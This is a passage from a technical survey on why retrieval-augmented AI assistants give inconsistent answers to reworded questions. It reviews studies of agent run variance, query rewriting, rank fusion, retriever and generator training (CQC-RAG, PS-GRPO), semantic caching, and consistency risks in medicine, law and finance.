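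Jang and colleagues also propose a causal chain in which human rewording leads the model to write different queries, the search then misses evidence, and the answer is wrong as a result. In Search-o1, query similarity correlated at −0.75 with how far the retrieved documents diverged, which is expected because different queries usually return different documents. It correlated at −0.35 with how often the search missed the evidence. The correlation between missing evidence and lower accuracy was weak, with a magnitude of 0.20. The chain is plausible, but these correlations don't establish it.

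### A language model inside the retriever

Some systems search a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. A language model must first translate the question into the database's query language. *Consistent Question Answering via Knowledge Graph Querying* (Drexler and Helmstad, 2025), a University of Gothenburg thesis, tests whether models do this consistently for paraphrased questions from the cleaned-up ParaRel set.

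For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both produce a query that follows the "original broadcaster" link from Homeland. If the second wording instead produces a query for an "aired on" link that the graph doesn't have, the database returns nothing, whereas a dense retriever would still return the nearest passages.

Drexler and Helmstad report that consistency was about 31 percentage points lower than in text-based baselines and accuracy about 11 points lower, although some configurations did well on particular types of fact. They also found that small changes in wording could determine whether the query matched the right link. The baselines differ in the collection searched as well as the search method, so the translation step may not account for the full 31 points.

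When a model writes the search queries, retriever consistency partly measures how sensitive that model is to wording. A team can separate the model's effect from the database's by logging the queries. If two paraphrases produce queries for different facts, the fault is in how the model translated the questions into queries. If the queries are the same but the results differ, the fault is in the database.

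### Which stage causes the variation between runs

Two studies from 2026 measure how much of the variation in agentic systems arises at each stage. Both ask exactly the same question each time, so they measure disagreement between repeated runs, not the effect of wording.

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, tested an agent that searches the web over several steps. In each step it writes queries, summarizes the results and updates its conclusions. The researchers raised the temperature of one of these activities at one step and used greedy decoding everywhere else. They ran 20 questions ten times each, with a search service designed to return the same results for the same query. This is how often two runs gave different answers at a temperature of 1:

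| Activity with sampling | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing queries | 51% | 43% | 34% |
| Summarizing results | 53% | 37% | 30% |
| Updating conclusions | 62% | 40% | 41% |

Sampling in the first step had the largest effect, probably because everything the agent writes there goes into its later prompts. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that updating conclusions matters most. Averaged over all their settings, it produced 49% disagreement, compared with 45% for summarizing and 41% for writing queries. That ranking is based on only 20 questions, so it could easily change.

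They consider an exact separation intractable because a random choice in one step becomes part of the next step's input. The percentages come from separate experiments, so they can't be added up as shares of responsibility.

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a system that Adobe uses to answer questions about product documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each. At least one run found the right page for 69.4% of the questions, but all ten runs found it for only 50.9%.

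An LLM judge compared every pair of answers to the same question and found 8,092 pairs that differed, about 24% of the total. The researchers then assigned each differing pair to the first step at which the two runs diverged:

| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Search, such as the number or content of queries | 43.9% |
| Only the final answer | 18.0% |
| Written reasoning | 17.0% |
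| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The number of searches the model started in parallel in the first round accounted for 20.1% on its own. For one question about usage reporting, one run started four searches and another started three.

Gupta and colleagues call the largest category "retrieval", but it consists entirely of choices the language model makes, such as how many queries to send and what to write in them. A bank with similar results would have to change how the model plans its searches, because a new embedding model would leave those choices as random as before.

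The first difference also isn't necessarily the cause. The researchers set aside the pairs whose answers agreed, so the table doesn't show how often those runs also started different numbers of searches. If those runs did so just as often, the number of searches would explain little about why answers differ. The method also favors early steps because it counts only the first difference in each pair. The shares depend on cut-offs for how similar two queries or passages of reasoning must be to count as the same, and the researchers did not test other cut-offs.

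In 185 pairs, the answers contradicted each other although the searches were practically the same. For example, one answer to a question about development sandboxes said that production sandboxes can't be reset, and another said that they can, with caution. So even a perfectly repeatable search would leave some contradictions.

### Tests that remain possible

A team can save the documents the model retrieved for the original question, then turn off search and give the model those documents with each paraphrase. This is the nearest equivalent of the fixed-document condition, and it measures how wording affects the way the model reads the evidence.

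In a more detailed replay, a team restores the recording up to a chosen step and lets the model continue from there. For the film question, the team could supply the first two searches and their results, then check whether the third query still differs between wordings. Moving the starting point one step at a time would show where wording begins to matter.

*AgentIdeaBench* (2026) tried the simple version on a different task, proposing research ideas. It gave each model up to ten papers, all at once, that the model's own agent had found earlier. The resulting ideas scored about the same as ideas based on papers that the benchmark's designers had chosen, but did not match the scores of ideas produced when the agent controlled the search. A replay may therefore be a poor guide to how consistent a live system is. None of the studies in this section replays a search with reworded questions.

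The closest comparison using repeated runs is *TaxoBench* (2026), in which models organize research papers into categories. Over three runs, results varied very little when the models received fixed input, and more when they had to find the papers themselves.

**Fixing the search query.** For every paraphrase, the team reuses the search queries from the original question. If the bank's own index is unchanged, this should return the same documents as a replay. Web results may differ, so the team has to save those as well. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a research agent, reports noticeably different results when the same query is sent to a search engine twice within a short interval.

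Zhai and colleagues tried a partial version in which their agent wrote several independent sets of queries and searched only for those that appeared in every set. Disagreement between answers fell from 62% to 50%, but disagreement between the cited sources barely changed. Adding a fixed format for summaries and reasoning lowered disagreement between answers to 38%. The test again used 20 questions and repeated each one with the same wording.

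Greedy decoding alone doesn't guarantee identical queries. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) repeated searches through long conversations at temperature 0. Each pair of runs selected exactly the same evidence for between 91.7% and 99.1% of 108 questions, but the searches that led to that evidence were not always identical.

The simplest way to hold the decision to search constant is to make the system search every time. Jang and colleagues ran this as a baseline, and on 2Wiki both models' answers varied slightly more than with DRAGIN. Unstable decisions about whether to search were therefore probably not the main reason for inconsistent answers there. But the system can still search with a different query for each wording, so a team would have to hold the query constant too before drawing a firm conclusion.

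Gupta and colleagues suggest making the search plan depend only on the question, with no random choices, but have not tested the idea. This would help a customer who submits the identical question twice, but not necessarily two customers who write "close" and "shut down", because the plan could still differ between wordings.

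## Reducing inconsistency at its source

A bank that knows where its disagreement comes from can pick a repair that acts on that stage:

| What the bank measured | Repairs that act on it |
|---|---|
| The identical question with identical documents gets different answers | Greedy decoding, reusing stored answers |
| Agreement rises sharply when every wording gets the same documents | Standardizing the search query, merging search results, training the retriever, reusing document lists |
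| Answers disagree even with the same documents | Training the generator |

Most published tests of the retrieval repairs measure whether results become more accurate, not whether they become more consistent across rewordings. A bank that adopts a repair therefore has to measure consistency again itself.

### Rewriting the question before the search

If software turned both customers' questions into "close savings account" before the search, the retriever would return the same documents for both. A bank with a list of common requests could do this by matching each question to an entry. A wrong match, such as "freeze" with "close", would retrieve the wrong documents. For open-ended questions, a language model usually writes the new query, but its query can still vary with the customer's wording, and a one-word difference can change which documents the retriever returns.

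Most rewriting methods are designed to retrieve better documents rather than to produce identical queries. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), rewriting helps most when questions and documents are worded least alike. In one method, HyDE, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the retriever then looks for real passages similar to it. When Cao and colleagues tried HyDE with ModernBERT Embed, recall rose by 2.61% on informal, polite, misspelled and hard-to-read questions, but fell by 5.43% on the original wordings and by 11% on questions translated into another language and back. Where the gap in recall between original and reworded questions narrowed, it did so partly because recall on the originals fell.

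A reranker, in this case a slower model that reads the question and each passage together, did better in the same study. Recall rose by 16.56% on reworded questions and 7.40% on the originals, while answer scores rose by 8.50% and 1.83%, respectively. This fits the earlier finding that many missing passages had only dropped below the cut-off, where a reranker can still recover them.

The obvious fix for typing errors is to correct the question. *QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) paired both misspelled and correct questions with the documents retrieved by each, covering all four cells of the test described under blame. Correcting only the question in the prompt improved the answers, as did swapping in only the documents retrieved by the correct question, and doing both worked best. The test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much more consistent either change would make the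 answers. Language models also tend to overcorrect, which could be a problem for a bank whose account names look like misspelled words.

### Merging the results of several wordings

Instead of settling on one query, a system can search with several wordings and merge the lists. The usual method is reciprocal rank fusion, which *MTRACE* (2025), a system for searching multilingual archives, applies in this form:

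RRF(d) = Σ_i 1 / (60 + rank_i(d))

Here rank_i(d) is the position of document d in the results for wording i. In the earlier savings-account example, the phone chunk ranks fifth for "close" and sixth for "shut down", and the branch chunk ranks sixth and fifth. Both score 1/65 + 1/66, or 0.0305, so the software needs a fixed rule or a third wording to break the tie. A chunk that ranks third for one wording and is missing from the other list scores only 0.0159. Merging therefore favors documents that appear in the results for several wordings.

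A language model normally writes the extra wordings from each customer's own question, so the two customers' sets of wordings can differ. If the sets were the same, the merged lists would be identical.

Merging can also push out useful documents. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (Medrano, Verma and Chhabra, 2026) tested merging at the computer maker Dell on 115 synthetic support questions. The system searched with each question and one rewrite, reranked both lists, merged them and kept the top ten. The two lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.28 with a cautious rewriting prompt and about 0.09 with prompts that asked for more variety. The right article appeared in the top ten for 51% of questions without merging and for 44% to 48% with it. Merging raised the share of questions with the right article in the top three by one to four percentage points, which was not statistically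 significant. Retrieval took about a fifth longer with merging.

Another option is to merge the results of two search methods. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* used rank fusion to combine a dense retriever with SPLADE. The fused system lost 7.9% of its score under conversational rewording, less than the dense retriever alone, and 13.6% under semi-technical rewording, more than the dense retriever alone. It still had the highest score in every style, so a bank might prefer it for quality even where it is less stable.

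### Training the retriever on paraphrases

A team can also train the embedding model to give paraphrases similar vectors. The usual method is contrastive learning. For a question q, the passage d⁺ that answers it and a set of passages d that includes wrong ones, training minimizes

−log [ exp(sim(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ_d exp(sim(q, d)/τ) ]

where τ is a constant. The loss falls as the question's vector moves towards the right passage and away from the others. If the training data pairs both "close my account" and "shut down my account" with the same passage, both vectors move towards it. *QE-RAG* uses this approach for misspelled questions.

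The improvement may not extend to new wordings. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) trained a small transformation of the vectors for legal search and tested it on 194 reworded queries. When the phrasing came from the training data, a version trained on rewordings found the right passage in the top ten for 87.6% of queries, compared with 79.4% for the standard version. When the phrasing was new, it did so for 77.8%, compared with 80.9% for the standard version. The last difference is only six queries, but there is no evidence here that the improvement carried over. A bank should therefore test a retrained retriever on wordings kept out of the training data.

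Close paraphrases may not be the best training data. In *The Wisdom of Many Queries* (2026), retrievers trained on varied questions about each document ranked multi-hop results better than those trained on close paraphrases. None of these studies reports how much training increases the overlap between results for two wordings, a figure needed for a bank with a large propagation gap.

### CQC-RAG: choosing an answer across wordings

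Sun, Liu and Shao (2026), in *CQC-RAG*, use paraphrases to choose between answers instead of to find more documents. They assume that a correct answer looks well supported however someone words the question, while an answer based on a misleading passage may look convincing for only some wordings. The system works in six steps:

1. The retriever searches once, with the original question, and returns a pool of documents.
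2. A language model writes four paraphrases, keeping names, dates and quotations unchanged.
3. A reranker sorts the same pool separately for each of the five wordings and keeps the top 5 documents, or 10 for multi-hop questions.
4. The generator, Qwen3-8B, answers each wording from its own top documents. It has to copy out the supporting sentence and base its answer on that sentence alone.
5. A separate model, Mistral-7B, checks each of the five answers and its supporting sentence against all five wordings. The software records the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" each time.
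6. The software returns the answer with the highest score.

If μ is the mean of an answer's five probabilities and Var their variance, the score is

S = μ − 0.5μ × Var

Suppose "phone" gets a probability of 0.87 for every wording, while "branch" gets 1.0 for four wordings and 0.4 for the fifth. "Branch" has the higher mean, 0.88, but its variance lowers its score to 0.855, so "phone" wins with 0.87. The variance penalty can't exceed 0.074, so the mean decides most choices.

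CQC-RAG answered 59.65% of TriviaQA questions and 32.62% of MuSiQue questions with an exact match. These scores are 4.76 and 9.12 points above DMQR-RAG, which searches with several rewrites of the question and merges the documents. SPARC-RAG came closest on MuSiQue, at 30.50%. CQC-RAG led DMQR-RAG by 0.40 points on PopQA and trailed it by 2.20 points on HotpotQA.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the instruction to copy out evidence. Without it, exact match fell by 15.92 points on TriviaQA and 8.60 on MuSiQue. Checking each answer only against the wording that produced it lowered exact match by 0.82 and 1.50 points. Checking across wordings had a larger effect in a separate comparison on MuSiQue, where a selection rule with apparently the same description scored 26.80%, 6.10 points below the full system. The paper doesn't explain why the two results differ. A bank could try the evidence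 instruction on its own first, since it needs no paraphrases.

For each question, the full method needs one search, one call to write the paraphrases, five generated answers, five rerankings and 25 yes-or-no scores. A plain system needs one search and one generated answer. Sun and colleagues argue that the extra delay is small if enough processors run the steps in parallel, but they did not measure it.

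They also did not test whether differently worded questions get the same final answer. Two customers' questions still produce separate searches, which may return different pools. The paraphrases are sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so even the same question can produce different paraphrases on another run.

### How PS-GRPO trains the generator

The Con-RAG paper leaves the retriever alone and trains the generator with a method called Paraphrased Set Group Relative Policy Optimization (PS-GRPO). Each paraphrase pᵢ of a question retrieves its own documents. The generator then samples g answers for each of the n paraphrases, and o_ij is the j-th answer to paraphrase i. Its reward is its average similarity to the answers for all the other paraphrases:

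r_ij = 1 / ((n − 1)g) × Σ_{u≠i} Σ_m sim(o_ij, o_um)

The next step compares each reward with the others for the same paraphrase. If μᵢ and σᵢ are their mean and standard deviation, the answer's advantage is

A_ij = (r_ij − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. Changing a token's probability by more than 20% in one update does not improve the training objective any further, which keeps the updates small.

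Suppose the generator samples two answers for each of three wordings, and similarity is 1 for the same procedure and 0 otherwise:

| Wording | Answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | phone, branch | 0.75, 0.25 | +1, −1 |
| 2 | phone, phone | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | phone, branch | 0.75, 0.25 | +1, −1 |

"Phone" becomes more probable for the first and third wordings because it is the more common answer, and this would happen even if "branch" were correct. The researchers therefore add a second, equally weighted reward for word overlap with the reference answer where one exists, as in the four short-answer sets. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, they use only the similarity reward.

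The actual training uses six paraphrases of each question (n = 6) and four answers to each paraphrase (g = 4), which makes 24 answers per question. Comparing each answer with the 20 answers to other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons. The researchers instead compare each answer with one random answer from each of three other paraphrases, which takes 72. This gives the right reward on average, with some added noise.

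The similarity function is BLEU, computed on single words for short answers and on one- and two-word sequences for long ones. BLEU is quick to compute, but changing a number barely lowers the score, as in the earlier refund example, so the reward does little to discourage such contradictions. Training on Natural Questions with BERTScore instead gave almost the same judged agreement (60.1% against 59.3%) with less similar wording, which suggests that the gains don't depend on teaching the generator stock phrases. Training with BERTScore also drew 37% more GPU power.

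### Agreement and accuracy after training

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B before and after training, in percent. Agreement is the LLM judge's score. Accuracy on the original wordings is exact match for the first four sets and judged accuracy for the last two:

| Question set | End-to-end agreement | Agreement with fixed documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 → 91.3 | 88.5 → 93.0 | 56 → 77 |
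| HotpotQA | 62.5 → 73.6 | 71.9 → 88.2 | 37 → 45 |
| 2Wiki | 65.5 → 77.8 | 76.4 → 95.5 | 28 → 39 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 → 72.3 | 69.7 → 92.7 | 8 → 23 |
| ELI5 | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74.2 → 80.8 | 74 → 78 |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 → 59.3 | 68.2 → 75.5 | 61 → 59 |

End-to-end agreement rose in every case, by 6 to 24 points. It also rose on all five sets tested with Qwen-2.5-3B. The smallest gain for Llama, on Natural Questions, came with a two-point fall in accuracy, or about two answers if the set has about 100 questions.

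Exact match exaggerates some of the gains in accuracy, because a generator can also score higher by giving the same answer in fewer words. Training limited short answers to 16 tokens and rewarded word overlap with short references. On 2Wiki, Llama's exact match rose by 11 points, but its relaxed match, the share of answers that contain the reference, rose only from 37% to 40%. Qwen's exact match rose from 13% to 37%, while its relaxed match rose from 36% to 37%. The gains on TriviaQA and MuSiQue are better supported, since Llama's relaxed match rose from 74% to 83% on TriviaQA and from 12% to 25% on MuSiQue.

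The researchers suggest that rewarding agreement improves accuracy even without reference answers, because errors vary more between wordings than correct answers do. When they trained Qwen on TriviaQA with the similarity reward alone, exact match rose from 42.0% to 51.5%. Relaxed match rose only from 58.0% to 59.0%, so most of the exact-match gain may again come from shorter answers. The evidence from ELI5 is stronger, at least for Qwen, whose judged accuracy rose from 38% to 58% without reference answers.

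Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the generator learns to reproduce a reference answer for each paraphrase, gave mixed results. With Qwen on HotpotQA and 2Wiki, it came within about a point of PS-GRPO on end-to-end agreement. With Llama on Natural Questions, it lowered agreement to 36.2% and judge-rated accuracy to 22%. A bank with short factual answers might therefore try this simpler method first, but should check both agreement and accuracy before using it for long answers.

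### Whether the trained generator absorbs retrieval variation

The paper presents the trained generator as robust to changes in the retrieved documents. If it is, giving every paraphrase the same documents should help less than before, and the propagation gap should shrink. For Llama, it shrank on only three of the six sets:

| Question set | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Gap as share of agreement with fixed documents |
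|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10.7 | 1.7 | 12% → 2% |
| HotpotQA | 9.4 | 14.6 | 13% → 17% |
| 2Wiki | 10.9 | 17.7 | 14% → 19% |
| MuSiQue | 21.5 | 20.4 | 31% → 22% |
| ELI5 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 15% → 10% |
| Natural Questions | 15.0 | 16.2 | 22% → 21% |

The gap grew where agreement with fixed documents rose faster than agreement end to end. The gap can grow even if the generator is no more sensitive to its documents, because different documents can break agreement only in pairs that would otherwise agree, and training created more such pairs. To adjust for this, the last column shows the gap divided by agreement with fixed documents. The adjustment assumes that different documents never restore agreement. On this measure, Natural Questions hardly changed.

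The claim clearly holds on TriviaQA. The MuSiQue and ELI5 results also support it, but the HotpotQA and 2Wiki results do not. With Qwen, the gap shrank on four of the five datasets and again grew on 2Wiki, from 8.1 to 12.5 points. The samples are too small to draw firm conclusions from any single change, but the overall pattern doesn't fit a generator that generally absorbs retrieval variation.

The paper's analysis of Natural Questions by document overlap gives a more detailed picture:

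| Document overlap | End-to-end agreement | Agreement with fixed documents | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 41.5 → 55.2 | 67.0 → 74.8 | 25.5 → 19.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 54.0 → 59.8 | 68.4 → 75.6 | 14.4 → 15.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 64.9 → 67.5 | 69.2 → 76.1 | 4.3 → 8.6 |

In the group where the documents overlapped least, end-to-end agreement rose by 13.7 points, compared with 7.8 points with fixed documents, so the generator became less dependent on the particular documents. The opposite happened in the group with the most overlap, although that group may contain only about 24 questions. Weighted by group size, the overall gap is about 15.4 points before training and 15.3 after, so its slight rise in the main results is probably not real.

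After the generator has been trained, further work on the retriever can be more promising. On 2Wiki, 22.2% of Llama's answer pairs still disagree after training, and holding the retrieved documents constant lowers that by 17.7 percentage points. A bank with similar results should stop training the generator and try to make retrieval more consistent.

A generator can also become less dependent on its documents by ignoring them. Suppose the bank's documents give the new closure fee of $30, but most of the sampled answers give the old fee of $25 from the generator's earlier training. The similarity reward is then higher for $25, because it doesn't depend on whether an answer matches the documents. The paper doesn't measure faithfulness, so a bank should measure it before and after training.

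### Agreed but empty answers

With only a similarity reward, a generator could earn a perfect score by answering every question with "Please contact your branch." To discourage this, the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward for the long-answer sets. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They set β to 0.05 for long answers and to 0 for short ones, where the reward for correct answers already discourages identical but uninformative answers.

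They advise choosing β by judged accuracy on separate questions, not by the training reward, which rises as the penalty gets weaker. They also list warning signs, including shorter answers and rising word overlap while judged agreement or accuracy falls. The fine-tuned Llama on Natural Questions fits the last pattern. Judged accuracy is a safer warning sign than judged agreement, because a judge would probably rate the answers consistent if two customers were both told to contact their branch.

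The paper doesn't report results for long-answer training without the penalty, so we don't know how much the penalty contributes. With the penalty, judged accuracy was 78% on ELI5 and 59% on Natural Questions, which rules out wholesale collapse. Some answers could still have become vaguer, because the judge checked for factual correctness, and a vague answer can be correct.

Tests on a different question set give further evidence that training does more than teach the generator stock answers. Llama trained on ELI5 reached 56.8% agreement on Natural Questions, compared with 53.2% untrained and 59.3% when trained on Natural Questions itself. Its accuracy was 57%, four points below the untrained model's. Training on Natural Questions raised agreement on ELI5 from 62.8% to 69.5% and left accuracy at 74%. In both directions, training on the other set produced more than half the gain in agreement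 that came from training on the same set. Both sets use the same Wikipedia collection, though, so less of the gain may carry over to a bank's manuals, which differ much more from either set.

Retrieving more documents slightly reduced agreement. With 5, 10 and 15 documents per question, the trained generator's end-to-end agreement score on Natural Questions was 59.3%, 57.8% and 56.1%, while its accuracy was 59%, 60% and 61%. The paper compares all three results with the untrained generator at five documents, so it doesn't show how much training helps at 10 or 15.

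### Greedy decoding and stored answers

Greedy decoding is the easiest fix, but it removes only the disagreement caused by sampling. Answers can still differ because the question is worded differently or because the system retrieves different documents.

A cache that reuses an answer only when the identical question comes in again removes disagreement between repeats, even when rounding would have caused it, for as long as the answer stays in the cache. A semantic cache also covers paraphrases. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes one that converts each new question to a vector, compares it with the vectors of earlier questions, and returns the stored answer to the closest one if their cosine similarity is at least 0.90. The two questions then get identical answers because the retriever and generator don't run for the second.

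This cache stores answers separately for each user session and deletes them after five minutes, so it would help when one customer rephrases her question within that time, but not when two customers word the same question differently.

The main difficulty with reusing stored answers is that similar questions can need different answers. "How do I close my account?" and "How do I freeze my account?" may well have a similarity above 0.90. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) tested a cache on 200 questions, 54 of which should have received a stored answer. With extra checks, such as whether the stored data had expired, the cache reused 47 answers correctly and none wrongly. With similarity alone, it would have wrongly reused an answer for all 146 others. The seven questions it missed went through the full system, which took longer and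 could have given each a different answer from the stored one.

*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) presents a cache that adjusts its threshold to keep wrongly reused answers below a chosen share of all questions. It stayed within the limit in every test on five streams of queries. The limit applies only on average, so a bank might still want to exclude questions from the cache where one wrong answer would be expensive.

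A cache also preserves mistakes. If the system tells the first customer the wrong fee, everyone whose question matches hers gets the same wrong fee until the entry expires. If the bank later changes its fees, customers keep getting the outdated answer until the entry expires or the software deletes it.

A more cautious design stores the list of documents instead of the answer. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system with separate caches for answers, lists of web addresses and page contents. When a paraphrase matches a stored list, the system fetches the current version of the same pages and the generator writes a new answer. This resembles the fixed-document condition, so the propagation gap roughly predicts how much agreement such a cache would add. The first customer's wording determines which documents are used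 for later customers whose questions match, so the bank should check that those documents contain the answer before reusing the list.

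## Consistency in medicine, law, finance and public services

If a bank's assistant tells one customer she can close her account by phone and tells another to visit a branch, the second customer loses an afternoon. The same kind of inconsistency can do much more harm to a patient choosing a treatment or a family applying for housing support.

### How inconsistent answers cause harm

Suppose two people receive the same disability benefit and want to work part-time. One asks a government assistant "Am I permitted to take up paid employment?" and is told that she can earn up to a monthly limit. The other asks "can i get a job and keep my money" and is told that he can't. Because he worded the question differently, he turns down a job he could have taken. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that in banking, disclosures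 that vary with a customer's phrasing can also lead to compliance failures.

How people write often depends on their education, age and first language, so the same people may repeatedly get worse answers. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier results that suggest this. Gourabathina and colleagues found that changes in tone, grammar and demographic details shifted language models' treatment recommendations by 7–9% on average. Wu and colleagues (not the team mentioned earlier) found that a GPT-4 system with retrieval could fully support its answers to only 30% of questions from the general public, and did better on questions from medical experts. The public and the experts may have asked about different things, so wording may explain only part of that difference.

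An answer that varies is also hard to investigate. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant told her closing an account was free, and then the bank charged her $30. When staff enter her question, the assistant says the fee is $30. She may have misread the answer, the index may have changed since, or the generator may make this mistake only occasionally. If it makes the mistake 5% of the time, staff have a 36% chance of not seeing it in 20 reruns, and they need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The bank therefore has to log the answer to establish what the assistant told her, and the question, the text of the retrieved chunks, the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings to help staff find the cause.

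Finally, an answer can change after someone has approved it. A bank's lawyers might approve the assistant's answer on overdraft charges in March, and another team might add pages on a different product in April. If those pages displace the relevant chunk, customers no longer get the approved answer. Ning and Li's audit detected such changes while accuracy barely moved. They distinguish utility, which is whether a new version is better on average, from compatibility, which is whether it preserves the answers that people and other software already rely on.

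### Measurements in medicine

Yun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a retrieval-augmented setting with fixed documents from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials. Each model received the same trial abstracts with two versions of a question, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", and wrote a short answer with citations. There were 6,614 such pairs.

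A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each answer and decided whether it reported that the medical outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. Two answers agreed if they got the same verdict. As a baseline, the researchers also ran the positive version twice. This is how often the answers agreed, in percent:

| Questions | Same question twice | Opposite framings | Difference (points) |
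|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.2 | 72.0 | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4 | 72.4 | 3.0 |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4 | 70.7 | 7.7 |

Almost a quarter of the pairs disagreed even with identical questions and documents. The models ran at their default sampling settings, so much of this disagreement is probably random variation, though the judge may also have confused "the same" with "uncertain". Changing the framing raised disagreement by only 4.2 percentage points, to 28%. A hospital that compared the two framings without this baseline would wrongly attribute all of that disagreement to how patients frame their questions.

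The effect was larger in conversations, where the simulated patient kept pressing in one direction, for example with "This means I should get X, that's safe right?" Some of these pairs differ in meaning as well as wording, as when one patient's doctor says a treatment will work and the other's says it won't. But the trials are the same in both cases, so a model that reports them faithfully should still describe the same result.

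Measuring text similarity or citation overlap would not have revealed the problem, because two answers can cite the same trials in similar words and still draw opposite conclusions. The average cosine similarity between two answers was at most 0.03 lower for opposite framings than for repeats, and the overlap in citations was at most 0.04 lower.

Yun and colleagues also rewrote some questions in plain language. "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" Answers to oppositely framed questions agreed about equally often in both styles, 71.9% of the time in plain language and 71.5% in technical language. The researchers compared plain questions only with plain ones and technical questions only with technical ones, so this doesn't show that a patient and a doctor get the same answer. They also note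 that the two styles could retrieve different documents in a live system, an effect their design excludes.

The other medical results come from models that interpret images without retrieval. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and found that paraphrasing reversed 14.6% of the answers. On average, rewording changed the log-odds of "yes" against "no" by 1.63, enough to move the probability of "yes" from 50% to 84%. When the researchers trained the model only to be consistent, it learned to give the same answer to every question. They avoided this by also rewarding correct answers.

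In the pathology study described earlier, rewording both the questions and the surrounding instructions changed 25% of the answers, more than paraphrasing alone did for any system. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* calls this instability disqualifying in a clinic, where the same case must yield the same diagnosis.

### Measurements in law and finance

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested models without retrieval, using identical wording each time. They took 500 US appeals court cases in which one judge dissented and had OpenAI's o1 condense each to the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed. They then asked three models which party should win, putting each case to each model 20 times at a temperature of 0.

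A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers named the other party. By this rule, 10.6% of the questions were unstable with Claude 3.5, 43.0% with GPT-4o and 50.4% with Gemini 1.5. The rule is strict because it counts a question with 19 answers for one side and one for the other as unstable, even though two of its answers picked at random would differ only 10% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had many nearly stable questions like this. All three models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

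Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases on which judges had disagreed, and the models' answers matched the court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight given to the same arguments. A litigant's result would still depend on the run, and the researchers compare this to the conduct of a Virginia judge who decided a custody matter by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed that judge from office.

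The evidence from finance is thinner. *RARE*, described earlier, draws on financial documents but scores correctness rather than agreement. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) describes a test that repeats requests and includes retrieval. The system fails if two runs cite different filings, but figures calculated from a database may differ by up to 5%. That tolerance may suit a company's profits, but it would accept a $26 fee in place of a $25 one. The paper gives $1.05 million instead of $1.00 million as an example of a failure, but the difference is exactly 5%, so a bank that adopts the rule has to decide whether a difference at the limit passes.

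No published study appears to have separated the retriever's effect from the generator's in a deployed medical, legal, financial or government system. Yun and colleagues left out the retriever, and the legal and imaging studies had none. The Con-RAG experiments used Wikipedia, and the study of Adobe's system repeated questions about software without rewording them. A hospital therefore has to run its own tests to estimate how much of its system's inconsistency comes from retrieval.

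### Whether more consistency is safer

Two hypothetical assistants each answer 100 questions and are wrong 30% of the time. The first gives every customer the same wrong answers to 30 questions and the right answers to the other 70. The second gives 30% of customers a wrong answer on each question.

The first assistant is much easier to check. Staff who test one wording of each question will find all 30 faults. With the second assistant they will also find about 30, but the other 70 questions will pass the test even though they are just as unreliable. This is a practical reason to agree with the Con-RAG paper that consistent errors are preferable to varying ones.

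But a customer who asks again is better off with the second assistant. If her first answer was wrong, a second wording has a 70% chance of getting the right one, and she can see from the contradiction that something is wrong. The first assistant would repeat its mistake, and she might take the repetition as confirmation.

Contradictions can protect people only if they notice and act on them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose responses the researchers had prepared. Theta was right half the time, and half of its responses included an explanation.

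Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta generated the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was free of contradictions and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself.

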